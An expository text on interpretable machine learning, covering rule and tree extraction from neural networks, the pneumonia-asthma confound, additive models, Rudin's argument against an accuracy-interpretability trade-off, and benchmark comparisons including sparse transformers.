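To find such rules, the program first groups a neuron's inputs by similar weight and replaces each weight with the average of its group. In one of Towell and Shavlik's examples, this gives three inputs a weight of 6.1 and four a weight of 1.1. If the threshold is 11, two large weights are enough to reach it because they add up to 12.2, but one large weight and all four small ones add up to only 10.5. The small weights therefore never make a difference, and the program removes them. It also removes any group that isn't needed to classify the training examples correctly. It then retrains the thresholds with the weights fixed, because the averaging may have changed when neurons turn on. Finally, it writes each neuron as a rule and simplifies it, in this case to "at least 2 of these 3".

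The rules are readable only if the neurons also have names. Towell and Shavlik therefore built their networks from rules experts had already written, with one neuron for each concept, and trained them on examples to correct the rules. They assumed that each neuron would keep roughly the same meaning during training. They admitted that this assumption can fail, especially if the original concepts are not enough for the task and the network has to use existing neurons for something new.

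One test was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. The starting rules, taken from the biological literature, recognised none of the 53 promoters among the 106 examples. After training, the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate on new examples than rules from four other methods, and about as accurate as the network. One M-of-N rule recognises a binding site if at least three of five particular DNA letters are in place. Towell and Shavlik called the rules "somewhat murky" but far easier to understand than the network's 3,000 connections.

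They also tried an artificial problem in which the correct answer was "yes" if exactly two of six conditions held. Starting from flawed versions of this rule, the network failed to learn even its training examples in seven of fifteen cases. Whenever the M-of-N method learned the concept, it extracted the correct rules.

The M-of-N rules agreed with the networks on 99% of the training examples for promoters and 93% for a second DNA problem. But on the examples the networks got wrong, the rules agreed with them only 10% and 31% of the time. The latter two figures rest on few cases, because the networks classified nearly all training examples correctly, but they suggest that the rules are a poor way to find a network's mistakes.

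### TREPAN

In 1995, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a neural network without starting rules or access to the weights. It uses the network as an oracle that can classify any case, and grows the tree from those classifications. The same procedure would work for other black boxes.

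TREPAN begins by replacing the correct answers in the training set with the network's answers, since the tree is supposed to imitate the network. It then repeatedly expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those for which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that 40% of cases reach with a fidelity of 95% scores 0.02, while one that only 10% reach with a fidelity of 70% scores 0.03. TREPAN would expand the second node first, because it accounts for more disagreements.

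An ordinary tree program chooses the condition for that node using the training examples that reach it, which run out quickly. In a set of 303 heart patients, four even splits would leave about 19 patients per node. TREPAN can generate more examples. It draws a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training set, makes sure that the artificial patient would reach the node, and has the network classify it. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 real or artificial cases for every split. Because it draws the features separately, some artificial patients may have combinations of values that no real patient has.

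TREPAN first picks the single condition that best separates the network's answers. It then tries to improve the split by adding conditions one at a time to form an M-of-N test, such as "at least 2 of these 3". A node becomes a leaf once it is very likely that at least 95% of the cases reaching it get the same answer from the network. The tree also stops growing at 15 internal nodes, a limit users can change to get a smaller tree or a more faithful one.

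Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that builds decision trees directly from the training examples. They measured accuracy and fidelity on cases not used in training.

| Data set | Examples | Network accuracy (%) | C4.5 accuracy (%) | TREPAN accuracy (%) | TREPAN fidelity (%) | C4.5 internal nodes | TREPAN internal nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
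| Promoters | 468 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional voting | 435 | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The trees TREPAN extracted were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They kept about four fifths of the network's accuracy advantage over C4.5 for heart disease, but less than a third for protein-coding DNA.

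TREPAN's trees also had fewer nodes, but each node can contain several conditions. Its heart disease tree had slightly more conditions than C4.5's (20.8 against 17.5), while its tree for protein-coding DNA had far fewer (36 against 155). Craven and Shavlik concluded from such counts that their trees were as comprehensible as C4.5's. They did not test whether people could use the trees, a test that Michie's ultra-strong criterion would require.

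The table also shows how many of the networks' errors the trees reproduced. On a yes-or-no question, a tree and a network disagree exactly when only one of them is right. For promoters, the network was wrong in 9.4% of cases and the tree in 12.4%, and they disagreed in 14.3%. Both were therefore wrong in (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3)/2, or about 3.8%, of cases. The tree made only about 40% of the network's errors, and nobody could have found the other 60% by reading the tree. By the same calculation, the trees reproduced 58% of the networks' errors for protein-coding DNA, 83% for voting and 90% for heart disease.

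### Safety analysis on extracted rules

In 2005, Taylor proposed extracting rules from a neural network, expressed in concepts that people understand, and running a formal safety analysis on them. This would have let engineers apply existing methods for logical systems to neural networks. MIRI's overview described the extraction methods as still fairly primitive and not widely used.

Suppose an analyst proves that the tree for heart disease never classifies a patient with certain warning signs as healthy. The same is true of the network only if it agrees with the tree on every patient with those signs. With a fidelity of 94.1%, they disagree on about 18 of the 303 patients. The network may therefore classify some of these 18 as healthy despite the warning signs.

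Even if the tree and the network agreed on all 303 patients in a test set, they could still disagree on up to about 1% of similar patients, by the same statistical argument that applies to a series of passed tests. The cases TREPAN invents are also only a sample, so they could easily miss a narrow spike in the network's output. The M-of-N method can itself create disagreements, because it removes weights that made no difference on the training examples but may matter for other inputs.

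The analysis can still help find faults. If the tree violates a safety requirement for some input, engineers can run the network on that input. If the network also violates the requirement, they have found a real counterexample. Otherwise, the fault was only in the tree.

Engineers could also run both the network and the tree, and send the cases where they disagree to a person. When the two agree, their answer is the tree's answer, so the proof about the tree covers it. On Craven and Shavlik's data sets, a person would have had to decide 4% to 14% of cases.

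A simpler solution is to use the tree instead of the network, but this would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points. To keep the network and rely on the proof, engineers would have to show that the rules hold for the network on every input. Craven and Shavlik mention that Sebastian Thrun had a method for verifying individual rules this way, but not for finding a concise set of them.

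## Why was the most accurate pneumonia model not used on patients?

In the mid-1990s, a medical research project set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Hospital care cost about 18 to 28 times as much as home care, and it could even be less safe for low-risk patients. The researchers had to choose between an accurate neural network and models that they could read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how they decided against the network and what kind of model might have served them better.

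### How much more accurate the network was

One of the project's two sets of records was hospital data on 14,199 adults admitted to 78 US hospitals in the late 1980s, about 11% of whom died. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They used each model to select the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, then counted how many of those had died. Whether they selected 10% or 60% of the patients, the death rates among those selected differed by no more than one percentage point between models.

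The Patient Outcomes Research Team (PORT) collected data on 2,287 patients, including some treated at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used the PORT data to predict death, severe complications or certain admissions to intensive care. The neural network had an AUC of 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774, which match the 0.86 and 0.77 that Caruana and colleagues quote.

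Choosing a readable model loses less accuracy than this gap suggests. Logistic regression had reached 0.829 with only 800 of the 1,601 training patients, and the researchers suspected that their feature selection caused the later drop. A set of 35 rules reached 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network's score. On the hospital data, the network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02.

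### The asthma rule

Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the rule-learning program produced the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing, so they tend to seek help sooner. Hospitals then treated them as high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

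The models had therefore learned the risk of death under the care that patients received. To decide whom to send home, doctors need to know the risk without hospital care. Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients would die at home but only 5% in intensive care, and that hospitals put all of them in intensive care. The records would show a death rate of 5%, less than half the average. If a hospital used the model to send low-risk patients home, the death rate among asthmatic patients would rise from 5% to 20%.

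The researchers knew that their data had this weakness in principle. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that the hospital data included no patients treated at home, so they had to assume that patients with a very low risk in hospital would not have a higher risk at home. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have avoided this assumption, but Cooper and colleagues considered such a trial unethical. The asthma rule identified a specific group for whom the assumption was probably false.

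Test accuracy could not have revealed the problem. The test patients were a random 30% of the same records, so those with asthma had received the same fast, intensive care. A model that predicted a low risk for them was right about their outcomes, and correcting it would probably have lowered its measured accuracy.

The 2005 analysis of the PORT data depended on a similar assumption. Cooper and colleagues estimated that following the network's advice could save US hospitals about $1.5 billion a year. Under that advice, 394 of the 686 test patients would have been treated at home, only five of whom had a dire outcome. But doctors had treated 132 of the 394 in hospital, so nobody knows how those patients would have fared at home.

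### Why the team set the network aside

The rule learner had found the asthma pattern, so the network had almost certainly learned it too. The team could have dealt with that, for instance by retraining the network without asthmatic patients. They were more worried about patterns nobody had noticed. Since the network was more accurate than the rules, it might have learned patterns the rules had missed. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment. The network might then have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending pregnant women home.

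The team decided to go ahead only with models people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the team could correct this by changing one negative weight to zero or to a positive number.

A member of the project gave this account about twenty years later. Ambrosino and colleagues' 1995 paper describes the rule learner but does not include the asthma rule. The pattern is better documented, because Caruana and colleagues found it again in the hospital data with a different method.

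### An additive model with pairs of features

That method was a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA²M:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a constant, and each fⱼ is a curve for one feature. Each fᵢⱼ is a grid for a pair of features, which the researchers display as a heat map. The right-hand side is the patient's risk score. A score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%, and one more point raises it to 23%.

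The curves come from boosting in which each tree may use only one feature. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes the procedure for the explainable boosting machine, a current version of the model. The program first divides each numerical feature into bins with roughly equal numbers of patients. Suppose its initial prediction is an 11% risk of death for everyone. Each patient's residual is the outcome, 1 for death or 0 for survival, minus the predicted probability.

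The program grows a small tree that predicts the residuals from age alone. If 18% of patients over 70 and 4% of younger patients died, the average residuals are +0.07 and −0.07, so the tree raises the scores of older patients and lowers those of younger ones. The program adds a small fraction of this tree to the age curve, recomputes the residuals and grows the next tree on another feature, such as blood pressure. After the last feature, it returns to age and repeats the cycle many times.

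Every tree in the age curve depends only on age, so the program can add hundreds of them into a single curve without changing any prediction. An ordinary boosted ensemble can't be reduced to such curves because its trees combine several features. For the pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues repeated the fitting on 100 random samples of the training patients and averaged the results. They used the variation between the 100 versions to draw error bars around each curve.

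The program adds pairs of features only after fitting the single-feature curves. It ranks all pairs by how well they explain the residuals and keeps the best k. It chooses k by cross-validation, which tests different values on patients left out of the fitting. The 46 features in the hospital data form 1,035 pairs, of which the model kept ten. One was age and cancer. Risk fell with age among patients with cancer but rose with age among those without it.

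Caruana and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They trained on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested on 100,823 from 2013, with 3,956 features per patient. LogitBoost in the table is a form of boosted trees.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
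| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA²M did better than logistic regression and the random forest on both tasks, and it nearly tied with boosted trees on readmission. The table does not include a neural network, but if the 1990s network kept its lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression, it would score roughly 0.86 on the pneumonia task, about the same as the GA²M.

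Most of the GA²M's advantage over logistic regression on pneumonia seems to come from the shape of its curves. The logistic regression used ranges doctors had chosen for each feature, such as ages 40 to 54. When the researchers gave the GA²M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The differences between models on pneumonia are small and come from a single test set, but Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found a similar order across five random splits of the hospital data. An explainable boosting machine without pairwise interactions averaged 0.853, a random forest 0.845 and logistic regression 0.837. Two medical tasks are too few to show how often additive models match black boxes, but larger benchmarks have since examined this question.

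### Editing a curve

The GA²M's term for asthma lowered the predicted risk, as the old rule had. A doctor who notices this can delete the term or redraw it. Suppose β₀ and a patient's other terms add to −2.2, and asthma contributes −0.5. The model then predicts a risk of 6%. Deleting the asthma term raises the predicted risk to 10%, and changing the term to +0.5 raises the risk to 15%. The fitting procedure shifts every term so that it averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions overall.

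The hospital data contain no asthmatic patients treated at home, so the doctor has to choose the new value by medical judgement and cannot check it by testing on the same records. Whether the term needs changing depends on the model's purpose. Caruana notes that an insurer forecasting deaths under the usual care should leave the term as it is.

The researchers also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. They suspected the same explanation as for asthma, and recommended further investigation and probably a correction. Nobody had recognised these two patterns in the 1990s, which supports the team's fear that the network had learned other patterns like the asthma rule. The researchers also discovered from the heart-rate curve that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, because the database used 0 for any normal or missing value.

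### What the curves can hide

Caruana and colleagues warned that adding or removing a feature and refitting the model would change some of the other curves, because features are correlated. The hospital data recorded both asthma and wheezing. Suppose every patient with one also had the other. Then a model with terms of −0.4 for asthma and 0 for wheezing makes the same predictions as one with 0 and −0.4, or one with +0.3 and −0.7. A doctor reading the last model would think that asthma raised the predicted risk, although the model lowered the risk of every asthmatic patient by 0.4 points.

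Real features overlap only partly, so such models differ in accuracy, but often by too little to choose between them. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, simulated an outcome that depended directly on three features. Replacing one of the three with a correlated feature that had no direct effect raised the typical error only from 0.528 to 0.539. Someone who read the second model could easily conclude that the replacement feature directly affected the outcome.

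*Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) points out that an effect can also move between a feature's own curve and its pair terms without changing any prediction. A doctor who deletes the curve for asthma therefore has to check every pair term that includes asthma. Removing asthma from the data before training would not be safe, because the model could express much of the same pattern through wheezing or chronic lung disease. Caruana recommends keeping such features in the data and editing the model after training, but this removes only the part of the effect that the model has assigned to the edited term.

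Chang and colleagues documented the problem in real data on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained two additive models to predict who would reoffend. The first was an ordinary explainable boosting machine, which takes the features in turn. The second was a greedy version, which always grew the next tree on whichever feature reduced the error most, so it gave little weight to features whose information was available from stronger, correlated ones. Their AUCs were almost the same, 0.743 and 0.745, but the ordinary model showed a clear effect of race, while the greedy model's curve for race was nearly flat.

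Someone who saw only the greedy model might conclude that its predictions had nothing to do with race, even if correlated features carried the effect. Chang and colleagues say there is no easy way to judge which model is closer to the true causes. They prefer the ordinary version for finding possible bias because it spreads effects over more features, so people are more likely to notice and investigate them. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving experts several models of similar accuracy instead of one. A doctor could then check whether asthma lowers the predicted risk in all of them.

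Some errors involve features missing from the data, so no curve shows them directly. Pregnancy was not among the 46 features in the hospital data, so a GA²M could have shown the pattern that worried the team only indirectly, perhaps in a pair term for age and gender. Large models also have too many curves to read. Reading all 4,456 terms of the readmission model at a minute each would take more than 70 hours. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting terms by importance, using measures such as the drop in AUC when a term is removed and the largest contribution it can make for any patient. The second measure could draw attention to a strong effect on a small group, but it could still miss an effect spread across several correlated features.

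## How much accuracy does an interpretable model give up?

On the pneumonia records, an additive model that doctors could read was about as accurate as the black-box models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that this is usual for data of that kind. The evidence for her view is strongest for tables of records with noisy outcomes and weakest for images and language.

### Rudin's case against a necessary trade-off

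In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her main claim is about structured data (tables with meaningful columns, such as age or the number of late payments). She says that when such data is well prepared, neural networks, boosted trees and random forests often do no better than logistic regression or a short rule list. In her work on problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not yet found a high-stakes one that required a complete black box.

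Rudin criticises a chart that the US defence research agency DARPA printed in a 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI. The chart places learning methods along a smooth curve, with the more accurate ones harder to explain. It isn't based on data, and its axes have no units. Rudin doubts that a fair version is possible, since it might have to compare a decision-tree program from 1984 with a neural network from 2018. Anyone can produce such a curve by removing parts of a complex model until it becomes less accurate, but a model designed to be simple from the start might be much more accurate than the stripped-down one.

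She also objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset, because in practice engineers keep correcting their data. From 2007 she helped to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City from repair tickets and cable records, some dating from the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was produced. Fixing these improved the predictions significantly. Rudin gives no figure for the improvement, and a team could also train a black box on the corrected data. However, she reports that the most accurate models she and her colleagues found were sparse.

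Rudin's best-known example is the three-rule list for predicting arrests. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use and that draws on more than 130 factors. This is good evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence that interpretable models can match black boxes learned from data, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

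The example does show how a complicated model can lose accuracy in use. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Clerks have far fewer chances to make an error with a list that needs only age, sex and prior offences.

### Rashomon sets

Rudin's explanation for why accurate simple models should be common starts from what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, the fact that many different models often have about the same lowest error. For a class of models F and a small margin ε, the Rashomon set is

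{ f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + ε }

Her argument is that if this set is large, it probably contains a model that people can read.

Noise in the outcomes makes the set larger. Outcomes are noisy if two cases with identical features can turn out differently, as two patients with the same records can. Suppose that chance reverses a share q of the outcomes, and that a model disagrees with the underlying pattern on a share d of cases. If the reversals are independent of the disagreements, the model's error is

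q(1 − d) + (1 − q)d = q + (1 − 2q)d

The disagreements therefore add only (1 − 2q)d to the error. Without noise, a model within one percentage point of the best possible error can disagree with the pattern on at most 1% of cases. That limit rises to 2.5% when q = 0.3 and to 10% when q = 0.45, so a much cruder model can come that close to the best possible error.

Noise also makes errors harder to measure. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of a measured error rate is about 0.3 percentage points if the true rate is 1%, and about 1.4 if it is 30%. In her 2025 reply to Breiman, Rudin bases the argument on this variance. It makes models do worse on new data than on the training data, so the analyst switches to a simpler class of models to avoid overfitting. A larger share of the models in that class look about equally good.

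Finally, a large Rashomon set may contain whole "balls", each consisting of one good model and every model within a certain distance of it. If the good model is a wiggly curve, such as a high-degree polynomial, the curves close to it include smoother ones, and a wide enough ball may contain a polynomial of lower degree. More generally, if every complex model has a simple one within distance δ, then any ball of radius δ inside the Rashomon set contains a simple model, which is nearly optimal because every model in the set is.

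The argument requires enough noise and a simple class that approximates the complex one well. The approximation could be poor if the outcome depends on interactions among six features and the simple class allows only two at a time. A large Rashomon set also doesn't guarantee a readable model, since it could contain a million neural networks that barely differ from one another and are all far from anything readable. Rudin originally inferred that Rashomon sets are often large because random forests, neural networks and support vector machines tend to perform alike on the same data. But these are all black boxes, so their similar performance does not show that a readable model would match them. Even if all the assumptions hold, the simple model may be worse than the best one by up to ε.

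Someone also has to find the simple model. CORELS, the algorithm that produced the three-rule list, looks for the rule list that minimises

training error + λ × number of rules

Here λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. With λ = 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it lowers the training error by at least one percentage point. Checking every list would take too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to exclude most of them, and it found the best list for Broward County in under a minute. Rudin acknowledges that such problems are computationally hard in general, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to build interpretable models.

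### Her reply to Breiman

Breiman concluded that accuracy usually requires complexity. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and simplicity because his idea of simplicity was too narrow. His simple models were linear models and trees from CART, the program he helped write in 1984. CART chooses one split at a time and never searches for the best tree, so its errors don't show how accurate a small tree can be. Newer programs find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

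Rudin also counts additive models as simple if they fit on a page. For example, an additive model can let the predicted risk of reoffending fall with age and then level off, which a linear model can't do.

She limits her claim to problems with noisy outcomes. Recognising objects in photographs is not noisy in her sense, because a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. She accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate vision and language, but says they "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems.

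Breiman's error rates fit this distinction only partly. His forest's lead over a single tree was largest on handwritten digits and small on the much noisier diabetes data. On the glass data, however, the forest led by 8.4 points but still misclassified 22% of the examples. Those errors may have come from having only 214 examples rather than from noise, and we can't tell which from the error rate alone.

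### The credit-risk competition

In 2018 FICO, the credit-scoring company where Hoadley had built his scorecards, held a competition in explainable machine learning. It told entrants to build a black box that predicts who will fail to repay a loan, and then to explain it. Chen, Lin and colleagues, including Rudin, instead submitted an interpretable model, which they described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). They won FICO's recognition award.

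*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the full comparison. Its data cover about 10,000 homeowners who applied for credit, with 23 features for each. About half of them fell at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years.

The model sorts the features into ten groups, such as those about the length of an applicant's credit history. Each feature value earns a number of points, and each group k turns its points into a risk of its own:

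rₖ = σ(bₖ + points for the features in group k)

A second layer combines the ten risks into the final prediction:

r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

The points change in steps, for example at 64, 71, 76 and 81 for an outside agency's risk estimate. For features whose effect on risk has a known direction, the fitting procedure allows steps only in that direction, so a better value never raises the predicted risk. The researchers called the model interpretable because every group is a meaningful small model and people can see the whole calculation.

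They also trained the other models twice, once on the original features and once on the stepped versions. The results are averages over ten test sets.

| Model | Accuracy, stepped features (%) | AUC, stepped features | Accuracy, original features (%) | AUC, original features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8 | 0.806 | – | – |
| Single-layer additive model | 73.6 | 0.805 | – | – |
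| Logistic regression | 73.1 | 0.801 | 69.9 | 0.771 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 73.2 | 0.800 | 70.9 | 0.782 |
| Neural network, two layers | 73.1 | 0.800 | 68.4 | 0.750 |
| Single tree (CART) | 71.2 | 0.771 | 70.2 | 0.757 |
| Random forest | 69.7 | 0.757 | 67.9 | 0.744 |

The additive model scored only 0.6 points higher than XGBoost, and accuracy varied by about 2 points between test sets, so it is safer to call the result a tie. Even a tie shows that the competition's organisers were wrong, on these data, to assume that an accurate model would need explaining afterwards.

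Preparing the features affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. The stepped features raised XGBoost's accuracy by 2.3 points and the neural network's by 4.7. Comparing logistic regression on the original features with XGBoost on the stepped ones would have shown a gap of 3.3 points, almost all of it due to the features. Efron had warned Breiman that researchers may put less effort into tuning the older method, and here that alone could have made a trade-off appear.

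### Newer measurements on tables

A single credit dataset can't show how much accuracy interpretable models typically give up, and the largest recent benchmark of these models, by Billa and colleagues, doesn't measure the gap because it includes no black box for comparison. They fitted their sixteen methods to 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. They counted a method as interpretable if people can work through the whole model, understand its parts or understand its algorithm. This broad definition includes k-nearest neighbours, which bases each prediction on the most similar training cases.

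Billa and colleagues found that explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were generally the best methods for numerical outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method was consistently best. A study that compares black boxes with only one interpretable method can therefore overstate the accuracy gap, because another interpretable method might have done better on the same data. They also found that methods designed to produce sparse models took much longer to train.

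In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) trained four black boxes (a random forest, boosted trees, a neural network and a support vector machine) on eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, among them diabetes, spam and wine quality. They used 20 random splits of each dataset. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear one. Out of 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black boxes would rank 83 wrongly, the additive model 100 and the linear model 117.

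Replacing straight lines with curves thus recovered half of the black boxes' advantage over the linear model. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the rest to interactions, which their additive model could not represent because it had no terms for pairs of features. Adding such terms might have narrowed the gap. But 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box, and the best one for each dataset presumably scored higher. "Interpretable" here means only that the model is a sum of one curve per feature, so the spam model had 57 curves.

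The study's main purpose was to test explanations of black boxes. The researchers turned each explanation into curves and used the sum of the curves to make predictions. The best method, SHAP, gave an AUC of 0.895, slightly below that of the additive model fitted directly to the data. A hospital that used a black box and showed its doctors these curves would get more accurate predictions, but the doctors would learn no more than they could from an additive model, because the curves leave out the interactions that provide the additional accuracy.

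*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) describes a method meant to make neural networks for tabular data readable. The method first trains an ordinary network. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then re-expresses the values in the first network's last hidden layer as new features, only some of which are active for any given case. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features. To give each feature a meaning, a program looks for a short rule that describes the training cases in which that feature is most active.

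The researchers measured performance by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 score combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of the class's cases that the model finds.

| Task | Logistic regression | Single tree | XNNTab | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
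| Customer churn | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| Credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 |
| Gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.638 |
| Cars | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

XGBoost beat the better of the two conventional readable models by only 0.015 on churn and credit, but by 0.098 on forest cover and 0.190 on gestures. This roughly fits Rudin's distinction, since whether a customer leaves or repays a loan depends on many factors that no table records. The study did not include an additive model or an optimised tree, either of which might have reduced the larger gaps.

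XNNTab came within about 0.02 of XGBoost on every task except forest cover, but its interpretability is debatable. One of its features for predicting income has the rule "at most 20 years old and working at most 24 hours a week", which covers only 43% of the people for whom the feature is strongly active. The model also uses some features for which the program finds no rule at all. Decisions about forest cover involve 115 active features on average. The weighted sum is transparent, but a neural network still computes its inputs, and the rules are partial descriptions added afterwards.

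Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, start from a stronger black box called TabICLv2, which has already learned from many tables and can take a new table as input and predict further rows without more training. Their method, TICL³, first fits one linear model to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole table. For each new case, it then selects the training rows whose TabICLv2 representations are most similar to that case's and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those rows. The final prediction is the sum of the two models' outputs.

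In 386 evaluations on classification datasets, TICL³ averaged 1.1 percentage points behind TabICLv2. It beat CatBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, in 266 of them. TICL³ is interpretable in the sense that users can see how much each feature contributes to a prediction, and the contributions add up to the score. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions don't show how the features influence which similar rows the model chooses or the weights it fits.

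Every patient also gets a different linear model, so a doctor can't review them all in advance. If the shared model contained the misleading asthma effect and a doctor deleted it, the second model could put it back, because it is fitted to the difference between the shared model and TabICLv2. An additive model with the same accuracy would be easier to correct.

These definitions would matter if governments adopted a rule Rudin suggests, which would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A regulator would have to decide whether XNNTab is interpretable, and whether an AUC of 0.900 counts as equal to 0.917. Her weaker proposal, that organisations using a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, would avoid the second question.

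### Images

Interpretable image models need a different form because a short list of pixels wouldn't explain how a photograph was classified. Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, called prototypes. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, such a network might match the bird's head, throat and feathers to prototypes from that species. It adds up the weighted similarities for each species and chooses the one with the highest total.

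Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, though harder to train. The prototypes are part of the calculation, unlike a description added later. But a deep network measures the similarity, and people can't follow why it rates two heads as similar. For example, a network could match two X-rays because they came from the same machine, and a doctor might think it had compared the lungs. She mentions a real chest X-ray network that had learned to use the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of equipment.

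A prototype network is therefore interpretable in a weaker sense than a rule list. It shows which parts of the picture mattered and what it compared them with, which may be enough for an expert to notice some mistakes.

### Language models with few connections

The best measurement of how much capability a language model gives up to be readable comes from OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, the small models of Python code in which training sets most weights to zero. Gao and colleagues measured capability by how well a model predicted the next piece of code, and readability by the number of connections in the smallest circuit that could still perform a simple task.

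To find that circuit, they deleted parts of the model by fixing each one at its average value. A search procedure deleted as much as it could while keeping the average loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They then averaged the number of connections over the 20 tasks. As a check, they deleted only the circuit, and the model's performance on the task collapsed.

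At equal capability, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller, which made them easier to read. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models with the same capability. If an ordinary model cost $10 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. A developer with a fixed budget would have to accept a much less capable model. Better training methods could reduce the extra computing power needed, but probably not eliminate it.

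In return, people can predict some of the model's failures. In one task, the model had to decide whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and uses a high average as the sign of a list within a list. The researchers predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because additional items lower the average, and on lists that follow a comment with unmatched brackets, because these raise it. Both predictions held for the complete model, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar capability.

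The limits of this approach are unclear. The researchers worked through three circuits by hand, which they picked partly because the circuits looked simple. In the bracket example, the six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing the task. Some concepts are still spread over several neurons. Complex behaviour in a more capable model would involve enormous circuits and might have no simple description.

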